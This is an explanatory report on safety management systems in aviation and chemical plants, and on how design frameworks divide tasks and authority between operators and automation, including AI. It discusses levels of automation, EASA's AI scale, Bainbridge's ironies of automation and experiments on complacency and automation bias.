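# How safety management systems model operators and machines, and what this means for AI decisions in physical systems

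## What a safety management system is

A safety management system is an organisation's set of policies, risk analyses, checks and training for controlling hazards in its operations. Airlines, air traffic services, airports and chemical plants have them, usually because a regulator requires it. In practice, the system consists of a reporting form, a meeting to rate the reported hazards, a list of unfinished repairs, a test schedule, a training plan and a manager accountable for all of these.

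The main examples here are two sets of rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, publishes one for airlines, air traffic services, aircraft manufacturers and others. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, issued the other for plants that hold dangerous chemicals in large quantities. Both deal with hazards. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the latest revision of its safety management standards, defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. For example, a worn brake is a hazard because it could lead to harm such as a runway overrun. The same text defines safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", so somebody must have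 the authority to decide what is acceptable.

### A month at an invented chemical plant

In this example, two liquids react in a reactor and give off heat. The plant and all its numbers are invented. An automatic controller reads the temperature and opens or closes a cooling-water valve to keep the temperature steady. A technician in the control room watches the readings and can open a separate supply of emergency cooling by hand.

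| Temperature (invented) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 140 °C | Normal operation under the cooling controller |
| 145 °C | An alarm sounds in the control room; the technician can open emergency cooling |
| 160 °C | A trip, an automatic shutdown that acts when a measured value passes a fixed limit, cuts off the feed |
| 170 °C | The reaction runs away, making heat faster than cooling can remove it; pressure climbs and a relief valve vents the vessel |

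The technician is the operator, the person who controls or supervises the system in real time. In an aircraft the operator is the pilot, and in a test vehicle it is the safety driver. In aviation rules, "operator" can also mean the company that flies the aircraft, but here such a company is called an organisation and "operator" always means a person. Automation is equipment that senses, decides or acts without a person doing so. The cooling controller and the trip are both automation.

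A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The plant's controller is programmed. An engineer wrote down how far the valve should open for a given excess of temperature, and anyone can look up the rule. If the plant had trained a controller on years of its own operating records, no such written rule would exist. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers of advanced AI in general lack a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic because they fit free variables to data.

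Early in the month, an operator on the night shift notices that the cooling valve is almost fully open, although the temperature is steady at 140 °C. She files a report. A strainer in the cooling-water line has begun to clog, and the controller has been compensating by opening the valve further, so the clog has not shown up in the temperature reading.

A week later, an engineer, a maintenance planner and an operator from another shift review the report, identify the hazard and rate it. They decide to add a second strainer beside the first, so that fitters can clean one while the other runs, and a flow meter with its own alarm. Before the new equipment goes into use, the engineer checks it against the drawings and tests the alarm. Each shift then learns what the alarm means and how to respond. The planner also starts counting how often the valve opens past a certain point, since a rising count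 would mean that the measures are not working. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of briefing slides, calls this kind of metric a safety performance indicator.

A real US plant of this type would have to keep most of the temperature table on file if it held enough of a listed chemical. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the employer to record safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them, the design of the relief system, and the automatic safety systems. Written operating procedures must give the steps for correcting a deviation.

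### Rating the hazard

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Touzet and colleagues also cite an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick that starts with a scenario: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. The UK government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Operating companies usually assign a decision to each cell. The plant is invented, and so is its matrix, which is small.

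| Severity | Rare | Unlikely | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reduce |
| Serious injury | Accept | Reduce | Reduce | Stop |
| Several deaths | Accept | Reduce | Stop | Stop |

When the team rates the clogging strainer, it has to judge the likelihood of the whole scenario. A hurried team would look only at the clogging, which happens every autumn, tick "frequent" and stop the plant. In the full scenario, the strainer clogs in a hot week, the controller has already opened the valve fully, the temperature passes 145 °C, the operator misses or misreads the alarm, the trip fails, the reaction runs away, the relief valve cannot keep up and the vessel bursts. The team enters "several deaths" and "unlikely", which puts the hazard in a cell marked "Reduce". With the second strainer and the flow alarm in place, the team moves the hazard one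 column to the left, to "Accept", and a manager signs. Under ICAO's standards, an organisation must define in advance which levels of management may decide to accept a risk.

The matrix is quick to use, and it gets people from different departments to argue about the same thing. Its weakness for this report's subject is that a rating of "unlikely" includes a guess about how often a technician on a night shift will fail to act on an alarm, and nobody can see or check that guess in the matrix. To make it explicit, engineers have to give each safeguard, including the operator, a separate failure probability.

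### Why aviation and the chemical industry adopted such systems

After decades of accidents, regulators in both industries concluded that repairing equipment and correcting individuals was not enough. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* divides the history of aviation safety into four periods. Until the late 1960s, investigators looked mostly for technical faults. From the early 1970s they also considered human factors, such as the fit between a pilot and the controls, but they tended to study individuals without considering the companies they worked for. The idea of the "organizational accident", in which a company's culture and policies weaken its safeguards, emerged in the mid-1990s. Since the turn of the century, attention has spread to the interfaces between organisations, such as an airline and the firm that maintains its aircraft.

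The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model illustrates the third period. Defences stand one behind another like slices of cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors by front-line staff that have an immediate effect. Others are latent conditions, which may have no effect for years. At the reactor, the operator's silencing of the alarm is an active failure, and a manager's earlier decision to have only one technician per shift is a latent condition. The manager probably had decent reasons, since the manual describes such decisions as the ordinary balancing of limited money and competing priorities. In Reason's model, every accident involves both kinds of hole. This is more a premise than a finding, but it leads investigators to examine management decisions as well as front-line errors.

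In 2013, ICAO collected its safety management provisions from six annexes to the international aviation convention into a new Annex 19. The current revision, which applies from 26 November 2026, also requires certified heliports and certified companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally to have a safety management system.

The chemical industry's safety rules followed major accidents. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the official notice of the US rule, traces the European legislation to several large accidents of the 1970s, including those at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American producers and users of the same substance and found that its own standards covered routine daily exposure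 and, in many cases, emergencies such as spills, but not the precautions that prevent a very large release. In 1985 a leak at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people.

OSHA responded with a trial programme of special inspections, and concluded from it that an inspector has to examine a plant's management as well as its physical condition. The programme's report also argued against detailed equipment specifications, because they "tend to freeze technology", and recommended rules about how a company manages its process. In October 1989 an accident at the Phillips 66 company's Houston Chemical Complex, in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people. OSHA proposed its rule in July 1990, Congress ordered it in November to issue one, and the rule took effect in May 1992. The rule kept the preference for management over specification. For example, it requires an employer to set a safe upper temperature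 but does not give the figure. The text therefore does not ban a new kind of controller, and its safety depends on how well the employer analyses it.

### The two frameworks side by side

ICAO's framework has four components, divided into twelve elements. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* (2022), a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains how the components work together. Policy sets the objectives and assigns accountability. Risk management identifies hazards, assesses the risks and produces requirements. Assurance monitors whether the organisation meets those requirements and whether anything has changed, and the findings go back to risk management. Promotion covers training and communication.

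At the reactor, the night-shift report and the rating are part of risk management, the alarm test and the count of valve openings are part of assurance, and the shift briefings are part of promotion. Policy is harder to spot, but the month's work depends on it because it funds the strainer and must state when people who report something will not face discipline.

The US rule has fourteen elements and no components. The table pairs them with ICAO's by function, and some of the pairings are loose.

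| ICAO component | ICAO element | Nearest US element |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management commitment | None |
| Policy | Accountability and responsibilities | None |
| Policy | Key safety personnel | None |
| Policy | Coordination of emergency response planning | Emergency planning and response |
| Policy | Documentation of the system | None; several elements require their own records |
| Risk management | Hazard identification | Process hazard analysis; incident investigation; contractors |
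| Risk management | Risk assessment and mitigation | Process hazard analysis |
| Assurance | Performance measurement and monitoring | Compliance audits; mechanical integrity |
| Assurance | Management of change | Management of change; pre-startup safety review |
| Assurance | Continual improvement | None; audits come closest |
| Promotion | Training and education | Training |
| Promotion | Safety communication | Employee participation |
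| No counterpart | | Process safety information; operating procedures; hot work permit; trade secrets |

The two frameworks match well in the middle rows of the table, where both require the organisation to look for hazards, act on them, check the safeguards and review changes before making them. The US rule is more exact about timing. Under the eCFR text, a team must revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years. The organisation must give operators refresher training and audit the plant's compliance at least every three years. It must also begin an investigation within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. ICAO's framework sets no such intervals and leaves the organisation to fit the system to its own size and complexity.

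On senior management's role, the US rule has little that corresponds to ICAO's policy component. It addresses "the employer" throughout, while ICAO calls for a safety manager and a named executive who signs the safety policy and cannot delegate the accountability.

The unmatched US elements at the bottom are mostly technical. Aviation has equivalents for some of them in other annexes, on airworthiness, aircraft operation and licensing. A hot work permit is written permission to weld or cut near the process. The trade secrets element requires the employer to give its hazard analysts and investigators any information they need, including trade secrets, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It places no such duty on the supplier of a controller.

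"Employee participation" and "safety communication" are the least closely matched pair. American employers must consult workers on the hazard analysis and let them read it, whereas ICAO's element mainly covers communication from the organisation to its staff.

A company can satisfy every row on paper and still have a poor system. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* reports a common complaint that these systems are bureaucratic, remote from actual operations and too focused on preventing departures from procedure. The complaint has some force at the reactor, where the most useful event of the month was that an operator noticed something no procedure had told her to look for.

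### Certification and occupational safety

In certification, a regulator examines the design of a product, such as an aircraft or an engine, against set requirements and approves or refuses it. A safety management system covers an organisation's ongoing activities, and ICAO treats compliance with the rules for certificates and licences as its foundation. The two overlap at the manufacturer, which must run its own safety management system, but neither replaces the other. The reactor's relief valve can be properly certified for pressure and capacity and still fail to protect the reactor because a fitter forgot to reopen the isolating valve beneath it. Similarly, approving a learned controller as a product would not settle how a particular plant sets its limits, staffs its control room and reacts when the raw material changes.

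Occupational safety protects people from the harms of their work, such as falls, noise and fumes. ICAO's manual separates it from aviation safety by intent, since occupational programmes exist to meet an employer's duties to its staff, while Annex 19 covers only what bears on the safe operation of aircraft. The distinction is less clear in the chemical industry, because the US process safety rule is itself an occupational regulation and defines a catastrophic release by the danger to employees. Even there, process safety and occupational safety deal with different kinds of events. A plant can go years without a broken wrist while its automatic shutdown is out of order, and its injury record would not reveal the fault.

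### Where the operator appears in the rules

ICAO's manual describes a person at work using the SHELL model, named after its parts, which are software, hardware, environment and "liveware", meaning people. The model puts one person at the centre, and the analyst examines how well each of the other parts fits that person. For the reactor's operator, the hardware is the alarm panel, the environment is a control room at three in the morning, and the other liveware is the shift supervisor. In this model, software includes procedures, manuals and checklists as well as computer programs. That grouping suits a program the operator consults, but it suits a cooling controller less well, because the controller does work an operator would otherwise do, even when no one is watching.

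The binding rules go into less detail. The US rule lists "human factors" among seven topics that a hazard analysis must address, but the list doesn't explain the term. ICAO's 2025 revision recommends, but does not require, that organisations give specific consideration to human performance when they set up and run their systems. The US rule's eCFR text has only one firm instruction about who does what, which is that written procedures must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. ICAO's twelve elements have no firm instruction about this. Organisations otherwise decide how to divide the work between people and automation.

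## Dividing tasks and authority between operator and machine

Function allocation means deciding which tasks the operator does and which the automation does. At the reactor, someone assigned routine cooling to a controller, emergency cooling to the technician and shutdown to the trip. Engineers often make such decisions without noticing, because they automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Explicit methods for allocating tasks go back at least to 1951, when a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control.

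### Fitts's list

The report compared what people and the machines of the day each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
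| Inductive reasoning and judgement | Doing many different things at once |

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into functions, identifies the main ability each function needs, and assigns the function to the operator or the machine, whichever is stronger in that ability. A machine keeps the reactor at a steady temperature because this takes fast, repetitive corrections. Inferring that a strainer has clogged from an almost fully open valve takes inductive reasoning, so that function goes to a person. The method gives sensible results for simple control tasks like these.

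The list is out of date on perception, since trained software now recognises many patterns in images and sound. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes the boundary between human and machine as shifted or at least blurred. He warns that designers without an up-to-date comparison will fall back on the "left-over principle", which assigns people whatever the AI cannot easily do, whether or not people can do it. The list also leads designers to assign each function to either a person or a machine, although much equipment shares functions with its operator.

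### Ten levels and four stages

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels of automation to describe how an operator and a machine can share tasks and authority. Kirwan reproduces the levels in roughly this form.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts |
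| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer's own rules call for it |
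| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

It makes little sense to give the whole reactor a single level, because its functions sit at different levels. The trip is at level 7 if a lamp lights when it acts. The cooling controller is nearer level 8, because the technician learns how far the valve has opened only by looking. Emergency cooling is at level 1, because the alarm only alerts the technician, who decides what to do and does it.

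The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, and leave out how much of the looking and interpreting the machine has done before anyone makes a choice. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled this gap in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which separates four stages and gives each its own level of automation, from low to high. A hypothetical example is a tool for air traffic controllers that looks for pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

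| Stage | What the tool does | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects radar positions and flight plans | High |
| Analysing it | Projects each path ten minutes ahead and marks the pairs in conflict | High |
| Deciding | Suggests one new heading for one aircraft | Medium (level 4 of ten) |
| Acting | Nothing; the controller gives the instruction by radio | Low (level 1 of ten) |

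Under the 2000 model, a designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situational awareness, vigilance and skill. If the effects are tolerable, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong outcome would be, and adjusts the levels. The three researchers were more willing to recommend high automation for the first two stages than for risky decisions. That advice makes sense as long as the operator can see the data behind the analysis. If the conflict tool drops an aircraft from its projection, the controller still makes every decision, but bases those decisions on a false picture of the traffic.

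### EASA's scale for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew on the four stages to create its own scale, which applies only to systems with a learned component. The agency's March 2024 concept paper defines six levels, from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0. The last column of the table shows the conflict tool at successively higher levels.

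| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | The conflict tool at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction | Compiles statistics on past conflicts |
| 1A | Supports taking in and analysing information | Full | Marks pairs in conflict |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full | Also suggests headings |
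| 2A | Decides under direction and acts automatically | Full | Sends a heading to the aircraft, while the controller can check and stop each one |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | Takes over some conflicts and trades tasks with the controller as traffic changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Separates all the traffic; the controller steps in after an alert |
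| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Works with no controller |

A system is above level 0 if an end user interacts with it directly. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of EASA's latest draft, this is the only difference between levels 0 and 1. A level 1 system is 1B rather than 1A if it suggests a course of action. Suggesting a single radio frequency, which the pilot can accept or amend, is enough.

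At 2A the system starts to carry out tasks, and the user can still cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The division of tasks follows a fixed plan at this level, but at 2B the user and the system share a picture of the situation and redivide the tasks as they go. In EASA's example, the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim during a descent while the AI manages the speed, and the pilot leaves the throttles alone. Kirwan regards the step from 2A to 2B as the critical threshold, because no AI in today's civil aviation systems shares and negotiates tasks with front-line users in this way.

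At level 2B, the user can intervene in any action. At level 3A, the user can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it. For example, one person supervising a fleet of drones might end one drone's flight after an alert. At level 3B, the operation has no end user. In June 2026, EASA published a draft that extends its guidance to level 3. The announcement describes operations in which the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

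A system is classified at the highest level it can reach, even if the crew uses only its simpler functions. An applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level. Doubt can easily arise, partly because EASA's overview of the scale has the user carrying out all actions at level 1, while a later note allows some automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. Kirwan describes a prototype called COMBI that finds up to three airports for a flight that has to divert, and the crew picks one. He puts it at 2A or 2B because the crew can negotiate with it, but by EASA's boundary test it looks more like 1B because the crew chooses from a list.

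### Advice that arrives too late to check

Suppose the conflict tool, in its 1B form, displays a new heading forty seconds before the aircraft must start its turn, and the controller needs ninety seconds to check it against the other traffic. On EASA's scale she has full authority, because nothing happens unless she gives the instruction. But she doesn't have time to check the heading, so she can only pass it on unchecked, or reject it and look for another in even less time.

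EASA's boundary tests cover who selects and who acts, but not how long the person has to check the output. The concept paper mentions timing only in its definition of explainability, which requires information "with appropriate timing". The 2A condition that the user can cross-check every decision comes closest to covering this case. On a strict reading, a tool too fast to check could fail that condition. It would also be hard to place at 2B, which assumes active monitoring, so it would end up at 3A. That level seems odd for software that only displays a number, but it describes the controller's real position better than "full authority" does.

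Sheridan and Verplank's levels are more useful here because they separate approval from veto. At level 5 the machine needs the controller's approval, so nothing happens if the controller runs out of time. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the controller vetoes the action in time. Kirwan describes a level 6 prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which orders landings and take-offs at an airport with one runway. If the tower controller does nothing for a short period, the new sequence takes effect. A controller too busy to look therefore learns of the change only afterwards, as at level 7. Which default is safer depends on the task. A missed turn can be worse than an unchecked one, while an old runway sequence may be safe to keep or may already be out of date.

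A crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to find an alternative airport, while the COMBI software takes less than one. A crew that repeated the whole search to check the result would lose the time saved, so it has to check selectively, by querying the factors behind the software's choice.

EASA's 2026 conference paper acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question addresses the controller's forty seconds, but it is separate from the level. A later section discusses whether a right to override makes such a system safe.

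### Bainbridge's argument

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process control, explained why the human role is so often unrealistic. Her argument is roughly as follows, with the reactor added as an illustration.

1. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it more reliably than a person.
2. They cannot foresee or automate everything, so the operator keeps what remains. Mostly this means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
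3. People monitor badly when little happens. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance in which attention to a quiet display declined within about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.
4. If a computer weighs more factors, or weighs them faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable.
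5. Taking over needs skill at the controls and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. It also needs a grasp of the present state of the plant, which takes time to build up. The reactor's technician may not have adjusted the cooling by hand for a year.
6. The automation usually hands over when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more than ordinary skill at that moment.
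7. Good automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the reactor's controller did when the strainer clogged.

Operators need practice to take over when automation fails, but the more reliable the automation, the less practice they get. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

The third and fifth premises are claims about human performance, and the next section covers experiments that test them. The fourth is closer to logic, and it applies to the controller's forty seconds. Bainbridge did not show that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. A controller that prevents a hundred small deviations may make the plant safer even if it causes one clumsy takeover. She also proposed remedies, such as letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Designers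 can also avoid the problem by dropping the second premise for the most dangerous cases, as they did with the reactor's trip.

Aviation specialists still worry that operators will lose skills they rarely use. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*. One described the future pilot as someone "not doing much for a long, long time" who must then know the system well enough to find the root cause of a failure. Another pointed out that new pilots now learn as first officers beside a captain, so with only one pilot in the cockpit, a newcomer would need a captain's ability on the first day. Ten interviews are too few to establish how often skills will fade, but they add the problem of training new pilots to Bainbridge's problem of keeping current operators in practice.

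In Kirwan's project, the tower controllers who tried the runway assistant said they would probably use it when the workload was high, partly to avoid losing their skill. This would keep them in practice on quiet days, but they would be relying on the assistant when they had the least time to check it.

### The dispute over lists and levels

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that designers who allocate functions assume a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, the new equipment creates new work. The reactor's technician no longer adjusts the valve, but she has to learn how the controller behaves, notice when it is near its limit and decide when to step in. Dividing up the old job would not have revealed these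 tasks, because they did not exist before the controller did. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to focus on how people and automation coordinate, and they thought the ten levels and the four stages gave little help with that.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected to levels of automation on empirical grounds, and suggested in 2018 that the field might do better to stop using them as a basis for design. Researchers who use levels have generally expected more automation to improve routine performance but make things worse when the automation fails. Much of the support for this trade-off comes from simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that it did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. One plausible explanation is that a control-room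 crew works with colleagues, written procedures and many automatic systems at once, so the level of any one system may matter less than it does to a volunteer alone at a screen. However, licensed crews are scarce, and studies with few of them can miss a real effect.

The defenders have replied on both points. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Woods that the concepts behind their own model, including workload, trust and situation awareness, could be measured and were supported by many experiments. In 2018, Wickens and Mica Endsley, another leading researcher in the field, again defended levels as useful in design. A designer has to decide how much the machine will do, and needs a way to describe the options and predict their effects.

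Dekker and Woods are right to object when people treat a level as a description of the work. Their objection has less force against EASA, which uses levels to help determine which safety objectives an applicant must meet. A rough scale can serve that purpose, but a tool placed too low on it won't have to meet objectives that it should. This could happen with level 1B tools whose advice goes unchecked. The nuclear results are a stronger reason for caution about using the scales for prediction, because those results come from the kind of workplace where designers want to use them.

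### From an allocation to design requirements

Neither side's position gives engineers specific design guidance. Charles Billings of NASA tried to provide some in the 1990s, after a series of accidents that followed the introduction of computer screens in cockpits. His principles were that the human must be in command, must be involved in order to command, and must be informed in order to be involved. Kirwan's 2025 set is more extensive, with 165 requirements in eight areas, from roles and responsibilities to staffing and training, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. More than a quarter of the requirements concern what he calls sense-making, which is whether the operator can tell what is happening and why the AI recommends what it does.

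Each requirement is a question that a design team has to answer with evidence. The method starts with an allocation, such as "the AI advises and the pilot decides", and identifies what must be true for the pilot to really decide. She has to receive the advice in time to weigh it (number 18 in Kirwan's published selection). She needs displays of critical functions that bypass the AI, so that she can verify the aircraft's state independently (number 42). She should have seen the AI give wrong advice during training (number 41). If the AI hands back control unexpectedly, she needs enough information to take over safely (number 7), a requirement Kirwan traces partly to Bainbridge. The team answers yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, records its reasons, and changes the design or runs further tests where its answers are weak.

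Kirwan and the design teams applied the set to three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually spending a full day on each. One was FOCUS, a cockpit assistant for a pilot flying alone. A sudden event such as a lightning strike can startle a pilot and disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. A trained model detects the startle from sensor readings of the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. FOCUS compares this with where the pilot should be looking, given the emergency procedure and the state of the flight, and highlights the right instrument, such as vertical speed. Once the pilot has looked at that instrument, FOCUS moves on to the next one. The pilot can cancel it at any time.

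| Question (shortened) | Answer for FOCUS |
|---|---|
| Is the human still in charge? | Yes; the pilot can switch it on or off |
| Can the human adjust the AI to explore alternatives? | No; the pilot can act differently, but without any exchange with the AI |
| Is some explanation available? | Yes, on a side display, but pilots had little time for it |
| Can the human stay ahead of events, except for short periods? | Yes; the pilot is only reacting, but the period is short |
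| Does the human trust the AI without over-trusting it, and learn to recognise its malfunctions? | No over-trust, since pilots knew it was a prototype; no training on malfunctions |

The review raised 27 issues. The team reconsidered how the display shows that FOCUS is on, whether its highlighting might interfere with other alerts, and how the pilot keeps an overview of the flight while following FOCUS. It also added spoken prompts, which pilots had suggested after the first simulation. The questions led to design work but were less good at exposing weak answers. The fourth question makes an exception for short periods, and FOCUS is only on for a short period, so it was bound to pass. The fifth answer relies on pilots being cautious because they knew they were using a prototype, and pilots using a certified product would not have that reason for caution.

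Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots recover awareness and control quickly. Five pilots took part in the first simulation and twelve in the second, and both simulated a lightning strike in a fixed cockpit simulator. He gives no figures for how much FOCUS helped, and analysis of the second simulation was still under way. The samples are small, and one well-defined emergency is an easy test for software that works from standard procedures.

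FOCUS deals well with the problem of advice that nobody has time to check. It directs the pilot to an instrument, and she reads the vertical speed herself. Following the advice takes a glance, which also gives her the evidence. She would have to trust a tool that displayed "pull up" much more in the same few seconds. Highlighting the wrong instrument can still do harm by drawing her eyes away from the one that matters.

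The larger allocation decision came earlier, when FOCUS was made part of a concept for flying with one pilot. There is no second pilot to notice that a colleague is startled and take the controls, as there would be today. Item 38 in Kirwan's selection is whether enough skilled crew remain to recover the aircraft if the AI fails, and in this cockpit the only crew member is the startled pilot.

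## How people perform when they supervise automation

Bainbridge's argument relies on two claims, that people are bad at monitoring equipment when little is happening and that they lose skills they rarely use. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested the first claim, because attention can drift within an hour, while skills take longer to fade. Researchers use five terms for what can go wrong, and several can apply to the same control-room incident.

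| Effect | Meaning | Invented instance |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Too little monitoring of automation that has usually worked | The reactor's technician stops looking at the valve position, because the controller has held 140 °C for months |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's advice, or missing what it misses, instead of checking other evidence | A pilot shuts down an engine after a fire warning without looking at its temperature gauge, which is normal |
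| Loss of situation awareness | No longer knowing the state of the system, what it means and where it is heading | The conflict tool stops working, and the air traffic controller cannot say which aircraft are climbing |
| Mode confusion | Believing that the automation is in a different mode from its actual one | A pilot enters 3.3, meaning an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in a mode that reads it as 3,300 feet per minute, a descent about four times too fast |
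| Loss of manual skill | Doing a task worse by hand because the automation normally does it | A technician who last cooled the reactor by hand a year ago overcools it |

Complacency concerns where an operator looks, and it does harm only if something goes wrong while she is looking elsewhere. Automation bias concerns how she uses a machine's output, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the automation did not announce it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it. Complacency and automation bias overlap, because a complacent operator will also make omission errors.

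These distinctions matter when an organisation chooses a remedy. Practice restores manual skill but does not help a pilot who misreads the autopilot's mode. That pilot may be skilled and attentive, and mainly needs a clearer display. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, since it may reflect a misunderstanding of why people make these errors. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

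### Monitoring automation that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how the reliability of automation affects the person watching it. Forty people ran a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

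After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently under either pattern. They were therefore able to detect the failures, but did so poorly when constant reliability was combined with other work that needed their hands and eyes.

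Control room operators normally supervise reliable automation while doing other work. The reactor's technician also answers the telephone, signs permits and fills in the log, and unlike these tasks, the cooling controller never seems to require her attention. Nobody would make a controller less reliable to keep her alert, but the short period of manual control each shift that Bainbridge proposed might have a similar effect.

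Evidence from driving is less consistent. Partial automation steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, which puts the driver in the same position as other operators who supervise automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more often with the automation on. Some found that mental workload was suboptimal, while others found that it was similar to that of manual driving.

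### Missing events and following bad advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The trials contained 100 events that called for a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid was right on 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could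 make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 13 times as many of the unannounced events as students without it. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who thought the aid improved their accuracy, or who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, tended to make more errors. These correlations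 ranged from 0.44 to 0.66, and they do not establish whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

People without the aid outperformed people with it on the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, people with the aid gave five more correct responses, according to the figures in the NASA report. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid did better, but doesn't limit this to the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

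Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which an average error rate does not measure. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid therefore does more harm than good if an error on those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the others. In a cockpit the ratio could easily be higher, since the events a well-tested system fails to announce may also be unusual and dangerous. It could be lower if the automation fails mostly on trivial events.

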